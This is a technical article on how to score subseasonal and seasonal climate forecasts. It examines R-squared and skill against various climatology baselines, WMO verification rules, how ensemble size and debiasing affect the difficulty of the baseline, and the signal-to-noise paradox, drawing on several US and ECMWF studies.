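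ECMWF's *Verification methodology* for subseasonal forecasts also identifies the correlation part of the score as the best that a linear correction could achieve. ECMWF scores anomalies measured from each model's own climatology, so the bias term is zero by definition. A user who takes raw temperatures from the same model could therefore get a much worse score than the published one.

But users have to estimate the correction from past forecasts, and errors in that estimate lower the score. For the forecast with a correlation of 0.3 and a potential score of 0.09, a user with 30 winters of hindcasts could fit a straight line that converts forecasts into outcomes. Tipton's formula for a regression with one predictor gives an expected score of about zero, because errors in estimating the line's slope and intercept cancel the potential skill. With 30 winters, the correlation has to exceed about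 0.31 before such a correction can be expected to beat the average.

This is one reason to learn corrections from many places and months together, as the random forest in the US study does. The gain is smaller than it would be if each place's weather were independent, since neighbouring places have similar weather.

For the US, linear regression on the ensemble members uses the same 24 forecasts as the ensemble mean, but it can also remove bias, adjust the amplitude and give some members more weight. For temperature, it raised mean R-squared from −0.47 to 0.04, so much of the ensemble mean's poor score came from errors that a simple model could correct. For rainfall, the regression lowered the score from −0.08 to −0.11.

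### Does a positive score mean the sign is right?

In their 2020 comparison of ten methods over the US mainland, He and colleagues used relative R-squared, which compares forecasts with the long-term average from the training data. They write that a model with a positive score can at least predict the sign of the target correctly, meaning whether the period will be warmer or colder than usual.

The claim is true for a single forecast. If the observed anomaly is 2 °C, the average is off by 2 °C, so a forecast has a smaller error only if its anomaly is between 0 and 4 °C, which means it has the right sign.

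A set of forecasts can have a positive R-squared even when most of them have the wrong sign, because one large success can outweigh several failures. Suppose the observed anomalies at four places are 4, −1, −1 and −1 °C, and the forecasts are 3, 1, 1 and 1 °C. Three of the four forecasts have the wrong sign, but their squared errors add up to 13, compared with 19 for predicting the climatological average (an anomaly of zero) everywhere, so R-squared is 1 − 13/19, or about 0.32.

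R-squared can also be negative when every forecast has the right sign and the correlation with observations is perfect. For example, if the observed anomalies alternate between 1 and −1 °C and the corresponding forecasts alternate between 3 and −3 °C, R-squared is −3.

A weaker version of the claim holds. If the forecast's squared errors total less than the average's, the sum of forecast anomaly times observed anomaly must be positive. This means the forecast and observed anomalies agree in sign overall, with large anomalies counting most. Cosine similarity, the main measure used by He and colleagues, has the same sign as this sum. It resembles a correlation, but is calculated without first subtracting the averages. A positive relative R-squared therefore guarantees a positive cosine similarity on the same set of forecasts.

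A positive cosine similarity does not guarantee a positive relative R-squared, as some of the study's results suggest. The table shows how six of the study's models scored when forecasting temperature three to four weeks ahead in 2017 and 2018.

| Model | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative R² | Median relative R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Lasso (a linear model with a penalty) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
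| Encoder–decoder network | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Convolutional network with memory | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Fully connected network | 0.08 | −0.58 | −0.02 |

All six have a positive mean cosine similarity, but four have a negative mean relative R-squared. The encoder–decoder network and Lasso are almost equal on cosine similarity, but the network's relative R-squared varies more. The middle half of its values runs from −0.24 to 0.24, compared with −0.03 to 0.13 for Lasso. This wider spread is consistent with the network making bolder forecasts, which gain more when right and lose more when wrong.

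### Physics-based models with scores below −1

A year later, He, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Dynamical Models for Sub-seasonal Climate Forecasting*, found much lower scores for physics-based models. They compared four learned models with CFSv2 and NASA's GEOS model on forecasts of average temperature 15 to 28 days ahead at 508 places in the western United States. The test periods began in July 2017 and ended in March 2019 for CFSv2 and June 2020 for GEOS.

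On many dates, the physics-based models' relative R-squared across the map was far below −1. Of the learned models, gradient boosting, Lasso and a nearest-neighbour method mostly scored close to zero or above it, but the encoder–decoder network had some scores far below −1.

A constant model bias is unlikely to explain most of this, because the researchers had subtracted each physics-based model's own hindcast average. Along the Pacific coast, the physics-based models' forecasts correlated positively with observations over time but had a negative relative R-squared. He and colleagues conclude that these forecasts may have captured the timing of warm and cold spells but not their size. Each forecast averaged only four members, which leaves a lot of random variation.

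Two dates from the study show how the size of the predicted anomalies affects the score. On 6 January 2020, GEOS, the physics-based model, predicted cold anomalies across the region, down to about −8 °C, but the observed anomalies were warm, up to about 8 °C. A forecast with anomalies equal in size and opposite in sign to those observed has twice the average's error at every place and scores −3. Gradient boosting got only part of the pattern right that day, but its forecasts stayed within 1.5 °C of normal, which limited its error. On 12 March 2018, both models captured the pattern of warm and cold areas, and GEOS's larger anomalies were closer to those observed.

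The physics-based models also did better in the cold wave of early 2019, when anomalies in the central United States reached −15 °C. From December 2018 to February 2019, both averaged a higher map correlation than gradient boosting. The researchers note that learned models had few comparable events to train on, whereas the physics-based models could follow the upper-atmosphere disturbance that preceded the cold.

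These results are historical and describe small ensembles from 2017 to 2020. They remain useful because He and colleagues directly tested whether forecasts with such poor scores contained information. They trained gradient boosting and Lasso with and without the physics-based forecasts as an input, using the same training dates for both versions. Adding the forecasts raised mean map correlation by 0.03 or 0.04 in all four comparisons. For gradient boosting, it rose from 0.09 to 0.13 with GEOS and from 0.15 to 0.18 with CFSv2. The improvement was statistically significant in every case except Lasso with GEOS.

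## Which historical average should count as zero?

In the US study by Orlova and colleagues, climatology has a mean R-squared of −0.66 for temperature because its forecast is the average of 1971 to 2000, while R-squared compares every forecaster with the average of the test period. Climatology scores below zero wherever the two averages differ.

### Four possible references

| Reference | What it would be in the US study | Could a forecaster have had it in advance? |
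|---|---|---|
| Test-period mean | Average anomaly from April 2011 to December 2020 | No |
| Training-period mean | Average for each calendar month from January 1985 to September 2005 | Yes |
| Official 30-year normal | Average for each calendar month from 1971 to 2000 | Yes |
| Trend-following average | A line or curve fitted to past years and extended to the forecast date | Yes, if the fit uses only earlier years |

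The official normal, a 30-year average, is the most familiar of the four. According to the US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, it is often the standard for measuring skill.

No constant forecast has a smaller squared error over the test period than the test-period mean. At any one place, a forecaster's R-squared against that mean therefore cannot exceed its skill against climatology, as long as both scores use anomalies and climatology is an anomaly of zero.

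Orlova and colleagues point out that nobody could have used the test-period mean as a forecast. They describe the training-period mean as its best practical counterpart and call it their climatology, but the baseline they scored is the 1971–2000 normal. The midpoint of that period is more than nine years earlier than the midpoint of the training data, so the learned models could learn a more recent average than the baseline's.

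### Converting one score into the other

At a single place, climatology's mean squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the square of its bias. Its R-squared is therefore Murphy's bias term alone:

R² of climatology = −(bias / σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed anomalies. The median temperature score of −0.17 corresponds to a bias of 0.41 standard deviations, and a score of −0.66 to a bias of 0.81.

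The same relationship converts any forecaster's R-squared into skill against climatology:

skill against climatology = 1 − (1 − R² of the forecaster) / (1 − R² of climatology)

In the invented example of five winters, climatology's R-squared was −0.50 and the learned forecaster's was −0.20. The formula gives a skill of 1 − 1.20/1.50, or 0.20, so the learned forecaster beat climatology even though its own R-squared was negative.

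This conversion is exact at one place but not for averages over many places, so for the whole country it is safer to calculate skill from the mean squared errors. The learned stack's skill is 1 − 3.11/6.57, or 0.53, for temperature and 1 − 2.07/2.33, or 0.11, for rainfall.

| Forecaster | Temperature: mean R² | Temperature: skill against climatology | Rainfall: mean R² | Rainfall: skill against climatology |
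|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | −0.47 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Linear regression on members | 0.04 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Linear regression, all features | 0.05 | 0.46 | −0.33 | −0.16 |
| U-Net | 0.01 | 0.44 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.16 | 0.52 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Learned stack | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Five of these scores change from negative to positive. For rainfall, part of that change comes from how the two measures combine places, since climatology's own rainfall scores are close to zero.

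For temperature, most of the difference comes from the reference. The published scores can be used to estimate roughly how much of the stack's 0.53 comes from having a better average. Dividing a learned forecaster's MSE by one minus its R-squared gives a variance of the outcomes of about 3.8 °C² from the mean scores and 4 °C² from the medians. A constant forecast equal to each place's test-period average would therefore have had a mean MSE of about 3.8 °C² and a skill against climatology of about 0.42.

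That constant forecast would have been the same for a warm February as for a cold one, yet it would have achieved about four fifths of the stack's reduction in error. The stack's positive R-squared is better evidence that it predicted some of the variation from month to month. The stack's 0.53 is still the right figure for someone who would otherwise have used the 1971–2000 normals.

### How much of the penalty is warming?

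The 1971–2000 normals are centred on the start of 1986 and the test period on February 2016, about 30 years later. If temperatures rose steadily, climatology's bias would be three times the warming per decade. A variance of about 4 °C² gives a monthly standard deviation of about 2 °C. The warming rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show the effect, not measurements for the United States.

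| Assumed warming per decade (°C) | Bias after 30 years (°C) | Climatology's R² if σ = 2 °C | Climatology's R² if σ = 1 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.81 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | −0.36 | −1.44 |
| 0.54 | 1.62 | −0.66 | −2.62 |

Warming of about 0.27 °C per decade would be enough to explain the median score of −0.17. A typical place would have to warm twice as fast to reach the mean score of −0.66. Places with steadier temperatures pull the mean down, because the same warming is larger relative to their usual variation.

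Even so, warming alone probably does not explain the mean. This is an inference from the published mean squared errors, which aren't divided by each place's variance. A uniform bias of 0.9 °C would add about 0.8 °C² to the variance of 3.8 °C², for a total of 4.6 °C², but climatology's mean MSE was 6.57 °C². Reaching that would take a typical bias of nearly 1.7 °C across the country.

The extra error also seems to come disproportionately from a minority of places. Orlova and colleagues give a standard error of 0.11 for climatology's mean MSE across 3,274 places, which implies a standard deviation between places of about 6 °C², compared with about 1 °C² for the learned stack. Gradual warming would probably affect neighbouring regions more evenly.

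A mismatch between datasets is a plausible cause. The normals came from a global dataset produced by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, while the outcomes came from the Climate Prediction Center's daily temperature data. If one dataset is consistently warmer than the other at some place, the difference counts as a bias in climatology. Mountains are an obvious place to check, because the two datasets may represent different heights there. When comparing forecasts with weather stations, WMO (2023) corrects for height at 6.5 °C per kilometre. At that rate, a height difference of 300 metres would produce a bias of about 2 °C and add nearly 4 °C² to climatology's mean squared error there.

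The other scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The ensemble mean was also not fitted to the Climate Prediction Center's data, and its errors vary between places by a similarly large amount. The errors of every model fitted to those data vary much less. The researchers mention only the changing climate as a possible reason for the gap between climatology and the test-period mean. Scoring a climatology calculated from the same data as the outcomes would show how much each cause contributes.

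This penalty is small for rainfall. The median score of −0.01 corresponds to a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation, about what chance would produce.

### Corrections for short records

Climatology has some error even in a climate that never changes, because a few decades give only an estimate of the true average. If the years are independent, the average of n years has a variance of σ²/n around the true average. A new year varies around the true average with variance σ². The expected squared error of climatology is the sum:

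σ²(1 + 1/n)

With 30 years, the expected error is 3 percent larger than with a perfectly known average. With ten years, it is 10 percent larger.

The test-period mean has the opposite advantage, because it is calculated from the outcomes it predicts. Over m test years, its expected squared error is only σ²(1 − 1/m). A 30-year climatology tested on ten winters therefore scores about 1 − 1.033/0.90, or −0.15, even without warming. The effect is smaller in the US study, where only the average anomaly over all 117 test months lowers climatology's score. If months were independent and the climate unchanging, that average would have a variance of σ²/117 from the test months plus σ²/360 from the 360 months used to compute the normals, giving climatology an average score of about −0.01.

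Leave-one-out climatology removes the test-period mean's advantage by predicting each year from the average of the others. Suppose the outcome in one year is y and the average of all n years is a. The average of the other years is (na − y)/(n − 1), so the error is

y − (na − y)/(n − 1) = n(y − a)/(n − 1)

Leaving each year out of its own average multiplies every error by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of years, and multiplies the mean squared error by the square of that factor. The mean squared error rises by 23 percent with ten years and 7 percent with 30. Someone who scored the full ten-year average against its leave-one-out version without this correction would report a skill of 0.19 for a forecast with no skill.

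A forecaster still could not have had leave-one-out climatology in advance, because its average for 2012 includes 2013 and later years. It also has almost no warming penalty, because the years it averages surround the year it predicts.

### What the WMO standard prescribes

For single-value forecasts, the 2007 text of WMO's verification standard prescribes measuring skill against leave-one-out climatology. Its formula multiplies the sample variance, which divides by n − 1, by n/(n − 1). This is the same correction as multiplying the variance that divides by n by (n/(n − 1))².

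When weather in adjacent years is correlated, leaving out one year is not enough, so the standard recommends removing three years and predicting only the middle one. Researchers must repeat every step that uses the data, including calculating climatology and anomalies, each time they remove a group of years.

For a large region, WMO adds up the forecast's errors at all grid points and divides the total by climatology's total, calculated the same way. Points nearer the equator count more because their grid cells cover more area. The US study's mean R-squared instead divides at each place first and then averages the scores.

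Under the standard, results for different seasons should also not be mixed, and climatology and the verifying observations should come from the same data. It makes an exception for centres' own analyses when other data are unavailable. The US study departed from both rules by combining all months and taking its climatology from a separate dataset.

The current manual keeps much of this approach. WMO requires forecast centres to report the skill of seasonal temperature and rainfall forecasts against climatology, using at least 15 years of hindcasts. Centres must verify the forecast and the reference against the same analysis, a gridded estimate of past conditions. The US study met this narrower requirement because it scored every forecaster against the same outcomes.

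For subseasonal forecasts, ECMWF measures weekly anomalies in both forecasts and observations against an out-of-sample climatology, which excludes the outcomes being scored.

### False skill from combining different climates

Using a single average for places with different climates can make worthless forecasts look excellent. Suppose one station averages 20 °C and another 10 °C, and temperatures at both have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Their combined average is 15 °C. Forecasting 15 °C at both stations has an MSE of 4 + 25 = 29 °C², where 4 is the variance at each station and 25 is the square of the 5 °C average error there.

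| Forecast | MSE (°C²) | R² at each station | R² against the combined average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each station's own average | 4 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| A random past value from the same station | 8 | −1.00 | 0.72 |
| A skilful forecast with half the variance as its error | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Values drawn at random from the correct station score 0.72 against the combined average, only because one station is warmer than the other. Using the combined average also makes improvement look smaller. Halving the mean squared error raises the score at each station from 0 to 0.50, but raises the combined score only from 0.86 to 0.93.

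Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulated two imaginary islands where weather forecasting was impossible. For each island, they drew 40,000 days of forecasts and outcomes at random from the local climate. They scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed a fixed threshold. Three common scores should have been zero, but they rose as the islands' average temperatures moved further apart.

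The same problem affected real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day using the equitable threat score, which gives random forecasts a score of zero. The score was about 0.42 when they combined the whole country, but about 0.28 when they grouped places by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores.

Combining seasons has the same effect. If a place's monthly averages follow a smooth cycle from 12 °C below its annual average to 12 °C above it, the cycle has a variance of 72 °C². If temperatures also vary around each month's average with a standard deviation of 2 °C, climatology would have an R-squared of 1 − 4/76, or 0.95, against the annual average. The US study avoids these errors because it subtracts each month's normal and calculates R-squared separately at each place.

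Even with the right local averages, adding up errors across places gives more weight to places with more variable weather. Hamill and Juras suggest scoring each climate separately and averaging the scores instead, but they warn that outliers can distort that average when there are few data. They also suggest forecasting events that are equally rare everywhere, such as a temperature above the local 90th percentile.

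Their simplest advice is to check that climatology scores zero, as expected, before scoring anything else. In the US study, climatology was bound to miss zero by some amount because R-squared used the test-period mean. But its mean score of −0.66 is far enough from zero to justify checking whether the normals and the outcomes were comparable.

### A fixed normal or a stronger reference?

One reason to keep an official normal is that users can look it up, and many already think of a season as warmer or colder than normal. Another is that researchers cannot adjust it to make their model look better. Skill scores are also comparable if everyone uses the same normal, test years and observations.

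The disadvantage is that an old normal becomes easier to beat as the climate warms. Suppose the variance is 4 °C², warming is 0.3 °C per decade, and a forecaster has an MSE of 3.2 °C². Its skill is 0.33 against a normal centred 30 years before the test, 0.27 against one centred 20 years before, and 0.20 against the correct current average.

A more recent average reduces this bias but has more sampling error because it contains fewer years. The table gives the extra squared error of several references as a fraction of the variance, assuming independent years and steady warming of 0.3 °C per decade. Except in the first row, each reference uses data up to the year before the forecast.

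| Reference | σ = 2 °C | σ = 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year average centred 30 years earlier | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Average of the last 30 years | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average of the last 15 years | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Straight line fitted to the last 30 years | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Where monthly temperature varies a lot, a recent average does better than a trend line, because the error in estimating the slope from one place's record outweighs the benefit of following the trend. For steadier quantities, such as the average over a whole season, both are much harder to beat than an old normal.

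Warming has contributed to the measured skill of seasonal forecasts for years. Temperature forecasts have been more skillful than rainfall forecasts, and Barnston (2010) attributes part of that difference to forecasts correctly predicting more above-normal temperatures as the climate warmed, though they still predicted them too rarely.

In *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers* (2025), Palma, Peraza and colleagues trained a neural network on climate simulations to predict how each season would depart from the long-term trend. They used a separate smooth curve for the trend itself. The network generates an ensemble of many possible seasons. They tested the system on 2001 to 2021, with 1981 to 2000 as the climatology.

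They found that the skill of the temperature forecasts came mainly from climate trends. After they removed the trend, most of the remaining skill was in the tropics, with a few exceptions such as the west coast of North America. Their climatology and test period are about 20 years apart. If the trend is left in, warming is 0.3 °C per decade and the seasonal standard deviation is 1 °C, then forecasting the correct current average would reduce MSE by about 27 percent compared with forecasting that climatology.

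Palma and colleagues also argue that a learned forecaster adds value only where it beats both climatology and ECMWF's physics-based system. If it beats only the physics-based system, its forecasts may just be close to climatology.

Using the test-period mean as the baseline removes most of the credit a forecaster gets for warming, but some remains if the test is long. Over 40 years of warming at 0.3 °C per decade, a forecast that contained only the exact warming trend would have an R-squared of about 0.11 for a season with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Over a ten-year test of monthly temperatures like those in the US study, its R-squared would be about 0.002.

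The best reference also depends on what users already know. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, predicted when continuous monsoon rains would begin at places across India. Farmers use that date to decide when to plant. A static climatology gives a particular week the same chance of onset every year, whatever has happened so far that season.

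Static climatology can be a poor guide by late June. For a region around 18°N, it gives a 9 percent chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June. But if they have not begun by then, all the earlier dates are impossible. The researchers' "evolving expectations" model removes those dates and spreads their probability over the remaining ones, which raises the chance to 42 percent. The two figures imply that the rains have begun by 26 June in about 79 percent of years. A farmer can see whether the rains have begun, so a forecast that beats only the 9 percent figure may add nothing useful.

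Aitken and colleagues therefore conclude that forecasters should not distribute a forecast unless it beats the evolving-expectations model. They reason that some farmers will take a forecast at face value, and that those farmers benefit only if it is better than what they would otherwise have believed.

The stricter test changed the conclusion. Even after the researchers corrected the probabilities from NGCM, a Google model that combines physics with neural networks, the evolving-expectations model beat the corrected forecasts on some measures at longer lead times. They then blended NGCM and an ECMWF learned model with the evolving-expectations model, and the blend beat both baselines. In 2025, an Indian government programme sent the blend's forecasts to 38 million farmers.

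One measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of forecast probabilities. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score over 2000–2024 was about 25 percent lower than static climatology's, but only about 15 percent lower than the evolving-expectations model's. Dividing 0.75 by 0.85 gives 0.88, so taking account of whether the rains had already begun reduced the error by about 12 percent without using a weather model.

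## How hard is the ensemble mean to beat?

How hard the ensemble mean is to beat depends mainly on how many runs it averages and whether anyone has corrected its errors. The average of four uncorrected runs can easily do worse than climatology. The average of 100 runs from a good, corrected model is much harder to beat, because most of its remaining error comes from unpredictable weather.

### Why averaging helps

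Suppose the anomaly for a coming month is the sum of a signal and noise. The starting state of the ocean, land and atmosphere determines the signal, which has variance S. The noise is unpredictable and has variance N. In a reliable ensemble, each member has the same signal as the real outcome plus its own independent noise, also with variance N.

The average of M members keeps the whole signal, but its noise has a variance of only N/M because independent errors partly cancel. Subtracting the outcome removes the signal and leaves the ensemble's remaining noise and the noise in the real weather. These are independent, so their variances add:

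MSE of the ensemble mean = N/M + N = N(1 + 1/M)

Climatology always forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its MSE is S + N. The ensemble mean's skill against climatology is therefore

skill = 1 − N(1 + 1/M) / (S + N) = (S − N/M) / (S + N)

The skill is positive only if M is larger than N/S.

| Members | 5% of variance predictable | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
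| 4 | −0.19 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 9 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 51 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If a tenth of the variance is predictable, the ensemble mean needs more than nine members to beat climatology. A single member has an R-squared of −0.80 because its error includes both its own noise and the weather's. The mean of 24 members, the number in the US study, has an R-squared of 0.06, and adding more members cannot raise it above 0.10.

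Once an ensemble is large, adding members raises its skill only slightly. In the same example, going from SEAS5's 51 members to SEAS6's 101 raises skill from 0.08 to 0.09. The difference in ensemble size between hindcasts and real-time forecasts can matter more. *An ensemble of data-driven weather prediction models for operational sub-seasonal forecasting* (Weyn, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes ECMWF's 2023 subseasonal system, which had 100 members in real time but only ten in each hindcast. The formula gives a skill of 0.09 for 100 members and 0.01 for ten. A learned forecaster with a skill of 0.05 would therefore beat the hindcast ensemble mean but lose to the real-time ensemble mean that users receive.

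The formula assumes that members are interchangeable and have independent noise. CFSv2's 24 members only roughly fit these assumptions. The older ones probably contain less signal, so all 24 together are likely to be worth fewer than 24 fresh members.

One result needs no assumptions. For any ensemble and any outcome,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of the members around their mean

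The ensemble mean therefore never does worse than its members on average, although a single member can beat it by chance. In a reliable ensemble, the typical member has an MSE of 2N, and averaging can at most halve it. In the US rainfall forecasts for February 2016, the ensemble mean's error was two thirds lower than one member's. Either that member was unusually inaccurate or the members varied too much that month.

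### Getting more from a small ensemble

The mean of a small ensemble varies too much because some noise remains in it. Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, sets out the standard result that its variance is S + N/M. In a reliable ensemble, the best correction is to multiply its anomalies by the share of that variance that is signal:

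S / (S + N/M)

If a tenth of the variance is predictable, this multiplier is 0.10 for one member, 0.50 for nine and 0.73 for 24. Using it raises skill from −0.80 to 0.01 for one member, from 0 to 0.05 for nine, and from 0.06 to 0.07 for 24. A small ensemble that loses to climatology may therefore only need its mean shrunk toward climatology.

A forecast centre can estimate the variance of the model's signal without observations. It takes the variance of the ensemble mean and subtracts the average variance among the members divided by M, the number of members. With few members or few years, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. Roberts argues that researchers should report negative estimates because they show that the data are insufficient to measure the signal.

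Researchers can use the same algebra to compare ensembles of different sizes, even unreliable ones. If the members are interchangeable and their noise is unrelated to the outcome, the MSE of their mean equals a constant plus the members' noise variance divided by the number of members, M. Researchers who have scored a ten-member mean can therefore estimate the MSE of a 100-member mean by subtracting 9 percent of the noise variance from the ten-member MSE.

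### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Members of the same model share its systematic errors. If all of them are too cold by an amount b, averaging leaves b unchanged and the MSE rises by b². With 24 members and a tenth of the variance predictable, a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to cancel all the skill. For monthly temperatures with a standard deviation of 2 °C, this bias is 0.5 °C.

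Biases of this size are common. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) found that CFSv2 was on average 1.2 °C too cold over the contiguous United States from 2018 to 2021. ECMWF's model was only 0.3 °C too cold on average, but its warm and cold biases in the West partly cancelled.

The formula also gives a rough check on the US study. A reliable 24-member mean cannot have an MSE more than about 4 percent above the variance of the outcomes, even with no signal. For temperature, that variance was about 3.8 °C², so the limit is about 4.0 °C². The raw ensemble mean's MSE was 5.51 °C², so at least 1.5 °C² of its error must come from bias, excessive amplitude or other faults that a reliable ensemble would not have. For rainfall, the ensemble mean was already better than climatology, so it had less obvious error to correct.

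### The signal-to-noise paradox

Some ensembles have the opposite amplitude problem, because their signal is too weak. Scaife and Smith (2018), in *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science*, reviewed cases in which models seem better at predicting the real world than at predicting themselves. Researchers diagnose this with the ratio of predictable components (RPC):

RPC = correlation of the ensemble mean with outcomes / correlation of the ensemble mean with single members

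In a reliable ensemble, the outcome behaves like another member, so the ratio is 1 apart from chance variation. The paradox occurs when the ratio is above 1.

In this invented example, a quarter of the real variance is predictable. The model has the right total variance, but its signal has half the proper amplitude, so a sixteenth of its variance is signal. With unlimited members, the ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.50 with outcomes and 0.25 with individual members, which gives an RPC of 2.

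| Members | Skill if reliable | Skill with the weak signal | Best multiplier | Skill after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.74 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

Doubling the anomalies is the right correction only for a very large ensemble. With ten members, the ensemble mean still contains so much noise that the best correction is to shrink its anomalies, even though the model's signal is too weak. This is why *A statistical perspective on the signal–to–noise paradox* warns that extracting the signal might require large ensembles. A learned forecaster could beat an uncorrected ten-member mean just by giving its own anomalies the right size.

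It is less clear how often the paradox occurs in practice. Roberts and Vitart studied ECMWF forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a pattern of air pressure that affects weather across Europe. The RPC was about 1.5 for winter averages over days 16 to 45, based on 100 members and 80 start dates from 2001 to 2020. But it was about 1 for daily values throughout the subseasonal range, based on ten members and 3,120 start dates from 1959 to 2023.

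Chance can produce a high ratio when there are few forecasts. In simulations by Roberts and Vitart, a perfectly reliable 100-member ensemble with a true correlation of 0.2 had an RPC above 1.5 in 30 to 35 percent of tests with 30 forecasts. With 300 forecasts, this happened about 5 percent of the time. Thirty winters of hindcasts are therefore too few to diagnose the paradox when the correlation is that low.

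Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, extended the idea beyond correlations. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast can have a better expected score than the true probabilities. They score a forecast on imaginary outcomes drawn from it, then correct the forecast as far as the data allow and score it on real outcomes. They measure each score relative to the matching climatology. The signal-to-noise ratio is anomalous if the corrected forecast does better on the real outcomes than the original does on the imaginary ones.

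Under this definition, "better" means better relative to climatology. The anomaly can arise because the real climate varies more than the model's climate, even if the forecast errors are no smaller than expected.

Bröcker and Bach applied the method to SEAS5's 25-member winter NAO hindcasts for 1981 to 2009. The ordinary RPC was 1.29, but its 95 percent interval ran from −0.07 to 2.20. A version based on the whole forecast distribution gave 1.02, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.20. They found no evidence of an anomaly in these data.

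Scientists have not yet agreed on what causes the signal-to-noise paradox, but correcting for it does not require knowing the cause. Roberts and Vitart show that, for large ensembles, the usual correction is the same as a linear regression that minimises squared error. A study that uses a regression-corrected baseline has therefore already corrected for the paradox, as far as its hindcasts allow.

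### Raw, debiased and corrected means

Studies use as the reference a raw ensemble mean, a debiased one, or one corrected by regression for both bias and amplitude. The choice greatly changes how impressive a learned forecaster looks. The next table shows how much the learned stack of Orlova and colleagues reduced MSE relative to each reference in the US study.

| Reference | Temperature MSE | Stack's reduction | Rainfall MSE | Stack's reduction |
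|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 6.57 | 53% | 2.33 | 11% |
| Raw ensemble mean | 5.51 | 44% | 2.19 | 5% |
| Linear regression on members | 3.60 | 14% | 2.26 | 8% |
| Stack of simple baselines | – | – | 2.15 | 4% |

For temperature, the linear regression achieves about four fifths of the stack's gain over the raw mean. The stack's further 14 percent is the better measure of what the more complex models and extra observations added.

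For rainfall, the linear step makes the forecast worse, probably because the noise in its 24 fitted weights outweighs the correction. A regression on the ensemble mean alone would be safer, since the formula that gave a noise penalty of 0.11 for 24 predictors gives less than 0.01 for one. The study does not report this simpler correction separately, so the strongest simple reference for rainfall is the stack of baselines, which the learned stack beat by 4 percent.

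A fair test therefore needs the best simple correction for each variable, chosen on data outside the test period. A more elaborate correction is not necessarily a stronger baseline.

### When debiasing reverses the result

Weyn and colleagues built a 100-member learned ensemble at Microsoft by running five neural weather models from 20 starting states each. The models took their sea temperatures from ECMWF's physics-based forecast. The researchers compared their ensemble with ECMWF's 100 members on forecasts issued from July to December 2023, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. A lower CRPS is better, and for a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error.

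For temperature, the learned ensemble's CRPS was 17 percent lower than that of the raw ECMWF ensemble in week 1 and 4 percent lower in week 4. After the researchers debiased both ensembles, ECMWF's CRPS was about 3 percent better in week 4. They debiased the ECMWF forecasts using their average errors over the previous 20 years, combining three neighbouring start dates.

The effect was even larger over land. The learned ensemble's week-4 advantage over the raw ECMWF ensemble was 14 percent there, but debiasing still put the ECMWF ensemble ahead. Debiasing helped the learned ensemble much less. Weyn and colleagues suggest that it may have had less bias to begin with, or that its errors in hindcasts differed from those in new forecasts. Its hindcasts overlapped with its training data, so they may have given a poor estimate of its bias.

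Combining all 200 members gave slightly better scores than the corrected ECMWF ensemble at every lead time. A learned forecaster can therefore be useful in a combination even if it scores worse than the best baseline on its own. These results come from one six-month test of 2023 models, so they are a reason to choose baselines carefully, but they don't show what learned models can do now.

Debiasing a dynamical model does not always reduce a learned method's advantage over it. Mouatadid and colleagues trained simple models to correct subseasonal forecasts for the United States and measured skill as the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies from 2018 to 2021. For rainfall, their correction improved on the raw ECMWF model's skill by up to 69 percent and on the debiased version's by 70 percent, starting from a skill of 0.11. It also tripled the rainfall skill of debiased CFSv2.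 The percentages are large partly because the starting skill was low.

Past errors are also an imperfect guide to future ones, so a correction estimated from them cannot fully remove bias. The learned correction reduced ECMWF's average rainfall bias only from −8.1 mm to −6.2 mm. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that recent regional shifts in climate may explain such remaining biases.

### Comparing ensembles of different sizes

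Some studies still use raw references for their main results. In *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, Fahad and Singh (2026) trained a neural network to turn four runs of a US physics-based model, FIMr1p1, into 90 new members. They tested it on weekly forecasts up to four weeks ahead from 2021 to 2025. They compared the raw four-member ensemble with the learned system, which they scored with four members and again with 90.

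| Reduction in error against four raw members | Four learned members | 90 learned members |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, root mean squared error | 19.3% | 25.6% |
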